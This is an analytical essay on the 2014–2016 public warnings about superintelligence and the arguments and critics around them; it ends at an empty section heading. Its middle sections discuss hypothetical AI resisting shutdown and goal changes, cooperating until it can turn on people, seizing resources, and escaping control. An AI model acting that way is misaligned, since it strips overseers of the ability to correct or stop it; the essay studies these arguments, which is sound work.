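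The authors used the film to introduce a serious argument. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being organised so that they compute better than a human brain. Machines with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had realised in 1965, and trigger what Vinge called a singularity. They concluded that "an explosive transition is possible", which is much more cautious than Good's "unquestionably". They listed self-driving cars, a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri as signs of rapid progress. These examples showed that people were getting better at building AI, but none of the systems had improved its own design.

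They gave equal weight to the benefits, which might include an end to war, disease and poverty. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone was preparing. If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, people would not just reply "call us when you get here", yet they were treating AI in much that way. They wrote that there was little serious research on the problem outside non-profit institutes, and named four as examples. The first version, quoted in Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously*, called on everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", to ask what they could do.

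### Musk's five remarks

Musk had invested early in DeepMind, as TweakTown notes, and in Vicarious, another company that hoped to build a machine that could think like a person. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on AI because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

On the first weekend of August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also quotes a message in which Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought it increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

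He came closest to Good's argument on 8 October, when the writer Walter Isaacson interviewed him at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco. He said people did not realise how quickly AI was advancing, particularly if a machine was "involved in recursive self-improvement" and had a harmful utility function (a formula for what it tries to achieve). His example was a spam filter that decides the best way to remove spam is to remove the humans who send it. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* records that the audience laughed. Musk did not expect his rockets to help, because an AI catastrophe would probably follow people to Mars. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports that he also conceded he might read too much science fiction.

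Musk's most quoted remark came on 24 October at a centenary event for MIT's aeronautics department. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter AI and whether it was nearly ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* prints his answer in full. He said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". He then compared AI researchers to the man in stories who draws a pentagram, brings holy water and is sure he can control the demon. The comparison is about control rather than speed, so it would also fit a machine that took fifty years to become too powerful.

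News reports soon dropped the qualifications from Musk's guess. Live Science opened its report by stating that Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and the BBC used much the same phrase in December. Both quotations are accurate but omit "if I had to guess" and "probably".

Musk gave a date only once, in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had argued on the website Edge.org in November that fears of AI were largely a myth. The reply vanished from the site within minutes, but Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reproduces it. Musk wrote that progress was "close to exponential", that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could know how fast it was, and that the risk of "something seriously dangerous" lay within five years, or ten at most. He added that the leading companies thought they could stop bad superintelligences from escaping into the internet,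 but that this "remains to be seen". His spokespeople confirmed that he had written the comment but said he had meant it as a private email to Edge's founder, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

If the explanation is true, the comment may show what Musk believed better than anything he said on stage. It is also his weakest argument, because readers had to take his word for what he had seen inside a private company. Both deadlines have passed, the second in November 2024, and no digital superintelligence had appeared by then. Nobody can judge the forecast properly, though, because Musk did not say what would count as seriously dangerous.

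### Hawking's answer about his speech software

Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. On 2 December 2014 he demonstrated a new system from Intel, with software from the British company SwiftKey that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. The BBC asked him about the upgrade, which used a simple form of AI, and news outlets around the world reported his reply. He said that the primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He began that sentence with "I think" in the version from the news agency AFP, carried by Space Daily (2014), but BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* omitted those words.

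Hawking's reason was Good's mechanism. Full AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster. Humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete and "would be superseded". Good had not supported the first claim, and neither did Hawking, though it would be unfair to expect him to when he was answering a question about his keyboard. Still, anyone who doubts the explosion for the reasons Walsh or Thorstad later gave has grounds to doubt this warning too. The second claim resembles Vinge's comparison between machine thought and natural selection.

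Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, gave the BBC a more optimistic view. He believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", although he expected full AI within a few decades. He expected a good outcome but did not rule out the one Hawking feared, saying that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them.

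### Puerto Rico and the January letter

The Future of Life Institute hosted about 70 researchers at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark and others, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had set up the volunteer organisation in 2014 to reduce the risk of catastrophes from new technology. The organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission.

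The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. Three-hour sessions covered jobs and the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, and law and ethics. The Sunday afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, and a panel that included Vinge, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Hanson, Yudkowsky's old opponent, had been on the economics panel the day before. The organising committee included the founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. According to Pressenza, most of the AI researchers present guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

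The Future of Life Institute published its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 January 2015. It is four paragraphs long and mostly describes AI's success. AI had done well at recognising speech, classifying images and translating. Small improvements had become worth large sums of money, which attracted more investment and so more research. This feedback loop was driven by money and still relied on people to do the research. The signatories wrote that AI's great potential made it important to learn how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

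The letter never mentions superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or extinction. It takes one sentence almost word for word from the 2014 article, which calls the potential benefits "huge" because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. But it no longer lists an end to war among those benefits, and it omits the article's references to an intelligence explosion, Good, Vinge and aliens. An attached document on research priorities does have a section on superintelligence, along with sections on employment, autonomous weapons and the legal liability of driverless cars.

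This mildness helps to explain who signed. The list includes Hawking, Musk, Wozniak, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as the heads of AI research at several large companies and the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Walsh and Yampolskiy, who soon published opposite views of the singularity, both signed. The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers thought safety was worth studying, but they don't show how many expected an intelligence explosion.

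Many headlines gave a different impression. Live Science ran a fairly balanced report, which quoted the passage about disease and poverty, under the headline *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* (2015). In an essay that also first appeared in Live Science, Michael Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, dismissed robot takeover as a theme from science fiction. He complained of "harrowing headlines" and cited one that began "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning". AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) and CIO Australia's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* were calmer and summarised the letter accurately.

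Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was the angriest response to the coverage. It described the institute's letter as "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused reporters of lying about it, mostly by recycling old quotations from Musk and Hawking without calling anyone involved. The magazine spoke to Selman and to Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders. Krakovna was alarmed that the press had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. Selman said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and that he and his colleagues had wanted to calm the public and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data.

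Popular Science described the letter accurately, but was less accurate about the people behind it. A few days after the letter appeared, Musk gave the institute 10 million dollars for research and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Reporters who wrote that the signatories feared an AI takeover were wrong about most of them, but right about Musk and Hawking, and about the organisers, who had set aside an afternoon to discuss the intelligence explosion.

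### Gates and Wozniak

Gates expressed his concern on 28 January, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Gates did not address encryption. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* prints his full answer. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good "if we manage it well". A few decades later, he wrote, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk "and some others", and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

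Gates's answer does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He described machines that become steadily more capable over several decades, until they are capable enough to be dangerous. Arguments against an explosion therefore do very little to weaken his concern, since most of the sceptics, including Walsh, also expected machines to surpass people eventually. A critic of Gates would have to argue either that machines will never become that capable or that a very intelligent machine need not be dangerous.

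Gates did not call for a halt. In the same session, Design News (2015) reported, he looked forward to computers becoming very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years, and to robots picking fruit and moving hospital patients. His predictions about software proved much more accurate than those about robots. After he had discussed the subject on an earlier occasion, a reader in the LessWrong forum discussion *Bill Gates* was struck that Gates did not want to stop or slow down, even though he compared his position to Bill Joy's.

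The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted Gates with Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft's research arm, who had said a few days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. But Horvitz had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting and signed the letter. He may have thought disaster unlikely and still wanted somebody to study how to prevent it.

Wozniak told the *Australian Financial Review* on 23 March that "computers are going to take over from humans, no question", and called the future "scary and very bad for people". For years he had dismissed the idea that machines might surpass people within decades, but recent advances had persuaded him that Kurzweil's forecast was right (Entis, 2015, *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*). Kurzweil himself drew the opposite conclusion about what this would mean for people. Wozniak wondered whether people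 would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on", and said he did not know. He also thought that physical limits on computers might prevent them from taking over, as Quartz reported in *Steve Wozniak says world domination by robots could be thwarted*.

Other headlines left out the doubt. The headline of VentureBeat's *Woz goes off leash, disses the $17K Apple Watch* also said that computers would make humans into pets. Its reporter apologised for the headline in his second paragraph and called what Wozniak had said "very smart indeed". In June, the headline of Snyder (2015), *Apple's co-founder*, in *Fortune* presented as certain what had been one of three possibilities: "We're all going to be robots' pets one day".

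### A hundred years, a ban and an anthill

At Google's Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2015, Hawking said that computers would overtake humans "at some point within the next 100 years", and that people would then need to make sure the computers had "goals aligned with ours" (Salon, *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence*, 2015).

This time Hawking argued from biology and hardware, according to the longer quotations in Tech Monitor. He said evolution implies that there is no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a human's, so computers can in principle match or exceed human intelligence. He added that computers double in speed and memory every two years, and that even genetic engineering could not improve people so fast. The biological argument is a short form of Chalmers's argument that the brain is a machine, and it needs the further premise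 that a computer can do whatever an earthworm's brain does. The hardware argument is closer to Kurzweil's than to Good's, and is open to Paul Allen's objection that faster hardware does not supply the software. Hawking took much of the rest directly from the 2014 article, including the remark that the long-term question was whether people could control AI at all. CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015) reported that he also wanted researchers to coordinate their work carefully.

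A forecast that something will happen within a century is modest, since it would be correct whether the event came in 2030 or 2114. Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* (2015) presented this upper limit as the time remaining, reporting that humanity had "just 100 years left" before the machines took over.

On 28 July, Russell and Walsh presented a second open letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Many of the same people signed it, including Hawking, Musk, Wozniak and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and the press often treats it as part of the same campaign. But Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is about a different danger, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet some description. The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible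 "within years, not decades". The weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power developed them they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

These weapons would be dangerous because they obeyed their owners, whereas Hawking and Musk had worried about machines escaping human control. The weapons would not need to be nearly as intelligent as people, so Walsh could lead the appeal while rejecting the idea of an intelligence explosion. The letter was also much blunter than the one in January, as GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) observed. It described a nearer danger and called for a specific treaty. By the following day, over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed it,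 according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015).

Hawking's fullest statement appeared in October, in replies to questions that Reddit users had submitted on 27 July. He chose which questions to answer and took more than two months to write his replies, so they are better evidence of his considered opinion than the BBC interview. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the replies about AI. When a teacher told him that the press presented his view as a belief in "evil AI", Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants, and said he did not want humanity to be in the ants' position.

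Hawking also described the intelligence explosion more carefully than he had in December 2014, when he said that AI "would" take off. He now wrote that the crucial point comes when an AI is better than humans at designing AI, because it can then improve itself without their help. People "may" then face an explosion that leads to machines whose intelligence exceeds theirs "by more than ours exceeds that of snails". This version drops Good's unnecessary requirement that the machine surpass people at everything.

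He told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that human-level AI would or would not come in their lifetime, since researchers had reached no consensus. This was much less confident than his estimate of a hundred years, though not quite a contradiction, since a hundred years is longer than most lifetimes. Because it might take decades to learn how to make AI beneficial, he wanted the research to start "today rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on". The Independent reported this under a headline saying that AI could wipe out humanity "when it gets too clever".

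### How the speakers were connected

Most of the warnings came out of one small network, although Hawking, Musk, Gates and Wozniak seemed to have reached the same conclusion separately. Tallinn had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies dangers that could end or permanently ruin human civilisation, and he helped to pay for the Puerto Rico meeting. When the 2014 article appeared, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as Moss (2014) announced on the university's website. The article gave four examples of places doing serious research, including the centre and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The author notes in The Independent did not mention these connections.

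Bostrom was also on the board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as its *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted when Musk recommended his book. By January 2015 Musk was himself an adviser to the centre, according to its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Russell helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, spoke there on the long-term future of AI, and is the first signatory listed on the letter. Tegmark was the contact for that letter. His institute helped to organise the letter on weapons, and Hawking joined the institute's scientific advisory board. When Wozniak voiced concern about AI in March, Tegmark welcomed him to "the growing group of tech pioneers" in *Wozniak concerned about AI* (2015).

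Gates and Wozniak were further from the centre of this network, but neither claimed to have worked the matter out alone. Gates cited Musk, who had cited Bostrom, and Wozniak cited Kurzweil. The four men's warnings therefore amounted to fewer than four independent judgments. These connections don't make the argument wrong, since people who share a worry naturally join the same boards, but the fame of those who repeated it added little evidence to what Good, Vinge and Bostrom had already offered.

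In *Exploring expanding expertise*, a study of the warnings from 2014 to 2018, Galanos (2019) accepts that the prominent commentators were experts in their own fields but considers their knowledge of AI "questionable". This criticism is fair to Hawking, a cosmologist, and perhaps to Musk, who had seen AI mainly as an investor. It does not apply to Russell, who had spent his career in the field and had put his name to both letters and to the article that began the warnings.

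## Why the warnings spoke of extinction, and what their critics answered

An intelligence explosion could produce a machine that cured diseases and otherwise left people alone. Good and Vinge had both mentioned extermination, but neither explained in much detail why a superior machine would kill anyone. Benthall broke Bostrom's argument into separate propositions, and the explosion accounts for only some of them. The explosion would give one system a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. People would be in danger only if the system also had goals that conflicted with their survival and nobody could correct it.

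### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), published two years before his book, gave reasons to expect such a conflict. He began with the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is. A superintelligence could therefore care about human welfare, or about nothing except calculating the decimals of pi.

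Many people feel that a really intelligent being would see that calculating pi was pointless. Bostrom replied with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about any pain he will feel in the future, unless it falls on a Tuesday. Philosophers may call this man irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could lack the ability to understand them and still plan extremely well. The reply succeeds partly because Bostrom defined intelligence so narrowly. It leaves open whether the machines engineers build will be able to plan well without also being able to understand such facts.

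The thesis also says only that a superintelligence could be kind, cruel or indifferent, so the argument needs some reason to expect bad goals. Bostrom thought a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values. That was a reasonable guess if programmers were going to write the goal into the code. Developers now train networks on enormous amounts of human text, and the resulting models contain a lot of information about what people value. But no line of the program specifies the model's goal, so nobody can find it by reading the code.

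### Why different goals lead to the same means

Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. He built on 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and named five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

The pi machine, for example, has no fear of death, but it will calculate no more digits once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It has a reason to stop people changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would calculate fewer digits. It can use more computers, and the energy and materials to make them. People might interfere, and their bodies contain matter it could use. A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. In Bostrom's example, a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips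 could go on acquiring resources to count them again, provided that its goal gave it no reason to avoid the extra counting.

Bostrom qualified all this more than his popularisers did. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and one that needs partners may change its goals so that others can trust it. An agent that faces equally powerful rivals may find that expansion takes too many resources. He admitted that nobody fully understood such cases. The thesis is most convincing for a machine with an open-ended goal and no serious competitors. A sudden takeoff would be the most likely way to get a machine without competitors, so Bostrom's case for extinction depends more on the speed of the explosion than the two theses suggest.

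### What a stated goal leaves out

Even designers who mean well may give a machine a dangerous goal. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible.

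Suppose, for example, that a machine decides how to divide 100 units of river water. If the farms get *x* units, the harvest is worth √*x*, and the machine's only objective is the harvest. People also care about the fish, which are worth √(100 − *x*), but the designers forgot to mention them. The best division is half and half, which gives a total value of 14.14. The machine will instead take as much water for the farms as it can reach:

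| Water the machine can reach | Harvest | Fish | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 7.75 | 6.32 | 14.07 |
| 90 units | 9.49 | 3.16 | 12.65 |
| 100 units | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The least capable machine does almost perfectly, but only because it cannot reach the last 40 units. As the machine becomes more capable, its score rises but people become worse off. Anyone who tested only the least capable one would have concluded that the objective was fine.

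Russell was right to write "often", because the damage depends on competition between the harvest and the fish. If the farms had their own wells, a bigger harvest would cost the fish nothing. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, makes a similar qualification, that his claim is likely to hold when the machine pushes some quantity as high or as low as possible but is less obvious otherwise. The post then argues that a moderate target can be dangerous too. If a machine should keep a quantity *v* at 15 and loses (*v* − 15)² points for missing, its average loss is

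(average of *v* − 15)² + variance of *v*.

Even when the average is exactly right, the machine can improve its score by removing anything that makes *v* vary, and people are a common source of variation.

### Why nobody might be able to correct it

Engineers usually notice a mistake like the missing fish and fix it. The argument for extinction also claims that they could not fix it in a machine far more capable than themselves. Such a machine would have a reason to prevent the correction and might be capable enough to succeed. Its earlier good behaviour would prove little. Bostrom pointed out that a machine built to calculate digits of pi might cooperate while that served its goal, then turn on people once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

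In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) described the risk as one of "unpredictability and potential irreversibility". They noted that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had clearly stated the problem of giving objectives to machines in 1960, and that it was still unsolved.

This is the least certain part of the argument. It requires a machine so far ahead that nobody can stop it, even with other advanced machines, and a faulty goal that goes unnoticed until then. If progress takes decades, engineers will meet many flawed machines that are still weak enough to correct. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, explained in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* why a machine might destroy humanity as a side effect, but acknowledged that these points alone did not establish a serious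 threat. The technical problem might prove easier than it looked, or governments might cooperate as they had done to protect the ozone layer.

### Demons, aliens and anthills

Most people met the argument not in this form but through images, some of which represent it badly. Musk's demon conveys the danger of losing control of something one has summoned, but a demon is evil from the start, and the argument doesn't require evil. The blogger behind SelfAwarePatterns told a commenter on *Should we fear AI* (2015) that when he read Musk or Hawking he didn't see the subtler worry, only "concerns about evil AIs". He was only one reader, but several prominent scientists also spent most of their replies on evil machines. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research centre founded by Paul Allen, also objected to the religious imagery. O'Reilly's *What AI needs is a dose of realism*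 quotes him complaining of "wild extrapolations" and of metaphor in place of data. Musk's spam filter, which removes spam by removing people, is much closer to Bostrom's reasoning than the demon is.

The 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek compares AI to an alien civilisation that announces when it will arrive. The comparison makes a good case for preparing early, but it is misleading because AI comes with no arrival date and people have a part in choosing its goals. Bostrom thought the comparison might even be too reassuring, because an alien would have evolved and would probably care about food, injury and its young, whereas a machine need not care about any of them.

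Hawking told the BBC that humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete with machines that redesigned themselves. This comparison conveys little besides the difference in speed. A faster species replaces a slower one when both need the same food or territory, and the comparison doesn't explain why machines would need what people need, though instrumental convergence does. It also encourages the idea that machines would inherit an animal's urge to survive and dominate, which critics found absurd.

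Hawking's image of an engineer who floods an anthill represents the argument best, because it includes both the difference in power and the absence of hatred. Tegmark told the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, after asking the interviewer whether she would stamp on an ant for fun. She said no. The image leaves out that people will build the machine and can try to make it care about them, which ants could never do with an engineer. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. That story illustrates a badly chosen goal, though Midas is able to have his wish undone.

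### Too far away to matter

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he wrote that with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentions of a lizard in 30 years. Deep learning, he argued, let a machine sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but gave it no intentions and no idea of what a cat is. Similarly, a Roomba circles over a dirty patch until it stops detecting the sound of dirt, but it does not know that houses or people exist. Brooks thought a dangerous AI would need to understand the world, manipulate objects better than people can, and know people well enough to outwit them.

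Judged by his own evidence, Brooks was too confident about the date. He cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that nobody knows. That counts against a forecast of "centuries" as much as one of "20 years", and Muehlhauser had recommended scepticism about both. Language models can now explain how a cat differs from a dog or a salamander, one of the abilities that Brooks said deep learning did not help with. His view about hands is better supported, since robots still handle objects much less well than people do.

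In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, famously compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had landed there. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not know how to work on the problem productively so far in advance.

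Most of the people Ng was criticising did not claim that superintelligence was near. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) explained that Bostrom and the institute expected human-level AI later than leading AI researchers did. They wanted to start early because they thought safety would take several decades of preparation. Solomonoff had taken this position in 1967, as The Conversation recalled after Hawking's BBC interview. He saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but wanted many people to think about the dangers beforehand because he expected the breakthrough to be sudden. Russell later revised Ng's comparison, saying the situation was more like preparing to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

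Ng expected a long wait because nearly all the value of deep learning came from data that people had labelled by hand. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data and said nobody could predict when it would come. It came within a few years, when networks that learned to predict ordinary text became the basis of today's models. His doubt about working so far ahead has held up better, because much of the early safety research concerned idealised agents, which resemble trained networks only loosely.

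The most official statement of this view came in September 2016, when Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had started and funded, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It added that no one had developed machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future. The panel had set out to describe a typical North American city up to 2030, so its finding barely applies to a danger that Bostrom placed after that date. Dafoe and Russell criticized Etzioni on the same grounds, because he treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. They wrote that by that standard people should ignore climate change.

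### Intelligence without a will of its own

Etzioni's better argument was that intelligence need not come with autonomy. People assume the two go together, he said, because they do in humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, but in a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni called it a fancy calculator that did not even know it had won. He also gave evidence of how narrow such programs were. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for software that could pass a standard science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. More than 780 teams entered, and he told Scientific American, in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, that none scored above 60 per cent, even on the multiple-choice questions alone.

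Bostrom could accept the distinction, since his two theses describe agents that pursue goals, not calculators. But developers can add autonomy, and they have good commercial reasons to. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reprints the AI researcher Joscha Bach's 2015 prediction that every large company and government would have to build generally intelligent machines or "be threatened with extinction" by those that did. Companies now sell AI agents for their ability to work for long periods without instructions. A program from Etzioni's own institute also soon did well on the kind of question in the science test, scoring over 90 per cent in 2019.

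The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, attacked the assumption that a clever machine would want power and accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that tyrants and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate. He found it telling that few prophets imagined an AI that developed along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate anyone. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, similarly argued that evolution gave people their violence, jealousy and greed for resources, and that machines would not have these traits unless somebody built them in. The biologist Mark Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, added that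 computers do not mind being switched off.

MIRI agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, which is the orthogonality thesis. It denied that anyone expected megalomaniac machines. Taking control is useful for almost any goal, so a machine could seek power without having a drive for it. Bostrom compared this to people filing tax returns without having a drive to do so. This also answers Pagel, since a machine that does not mind being off may still need to stay on to finish its task.

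I think it is fair to say neither side won outright.

The critics showed that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, but their opponents showed that a machine could do similar damage without that drive. It remained an empirical question whether real machines would pursue goals persistently enough for Bostrom's reasoning to apply to them.

### Whether people would keep control

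Professional AI researchers had considered the possibility of losing control of AI well before the public warnings. In February 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened by its president, Horvitz, met at Asilomar in California. The members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, but they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Their short report gave little argument for this scepticism, and its recommendation was close to that of the open letter of January 2015.

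Horvitz still held this view in 2015 because he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they put AI to use. His confidence therefore depended on their safety work succeeding.

In an essay that MIRI excerpts, Thomas Dietterich, who later became AAAI's president, divided an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system must experiment on the world, discover simplifying structures, design new algorithms or hardware, and then give its creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and that engineers could block it by limiting resources, as they do whenever they test a new device. Some people had objected that a devious system could talk its way past the limits, but he dismissed this objection as good science fiction. One laboratory can easily set such limits, but it is harder to see why a company would keep them if its competitors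 gained by relaxing them. Vinge made the same objection to safety rules in 1993.

Pinker trusted ordinary engineering to keep AI safe. He wrote that nobody needed a new moral philosophy to make table saws and cars safe, and that AI was progressing so slowly that people would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". This is a good answer to warnings of a sudden takeoff if he was right about the pace. But he also predicted that there would probably never be enough economic motive to build human-level AI, which several of the world's richest companies now state as their aim.

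Kurzweil's *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, published by Time on 19 December 2014, was less dismissive than its title. He granted that AI might become an existential threat but said it would not be the first, recalling the nuclear drills of his childhood, when he sheltered under a school desk. He cited biotechnology as a model, because scientists had agreed on safety guidelines in 1975, also at Asilomar, and had avoided serious accidents. He also argued that no single group would own AI, because a billion or more people already had access to it. But a virus does not plan ways around safety guidelines, as an advanced AI might, and a billion people may all be using copies of a few companies' systems, so that any fault in one system's goals would be present in every copy.

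### The charge of distraction

Other critics thought the talk of extinction was itself harmful. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argued that it hid the people behind the machines. He said automatic translation worked only because companies collected fresh examples from millions of human translators without paying them, then presented the result as the work of an artificial mind. He compared this to a priesthood that grows rich on offerings to its god. He also imagined cheap drones that kill people at random. He thought it would matter little whether terrorists or an AI had sent them, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. MIRI replied that focusing on the drones was like crediting human dominance to people's hands instead of their intelligence. This reply is partly convincing, because a clever opponent can find other weapons, but it doesn't address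 Lanier's argument about the unpaid translators.

Etzioni listed jobs, weapons and discrimination as neglected problems, and GeekWire reported that he made much the same case in a talk in Seattle. He explained that a bank's lending program might never see an applicant's race and still discriminate by using postcodes, which are closely correlated with race. Benthall wanted attention to go to policy on who may collect and store data. An AI researcher who had signed the January letter wrote in The Conversation that threatening AI was probably some way off, and that climate change, autonomous weapons and the effect on work needed attention sooner.

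In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and named Musk and Hawking among them. It feared that they would frighten the public and governments away from a useful technology. The Luddite label fits badly, because Musk was investing in AI and Hawking relied on it to speak. Dafoe and Russell compared such complaints to accusing engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting that nuclear power produces cheap electricity.

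In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) repeated the charge of distraction against a later generation of warnings. He argued that fear of superintelligence sends money to the wrong problems, lets the largest companies present themselves as the only safe developers, and persuades the public to accept present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse. These effects are plausible, but he did not measure them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi measured one of them in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. The experiments do not show how governments or funders behave.

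Etzioni's lending program optimizes for repayment but not fairness because nobody put fairness into its objective. Russell's argument concerns the same mistake on a larger scale.

### Unintended goals in trained models

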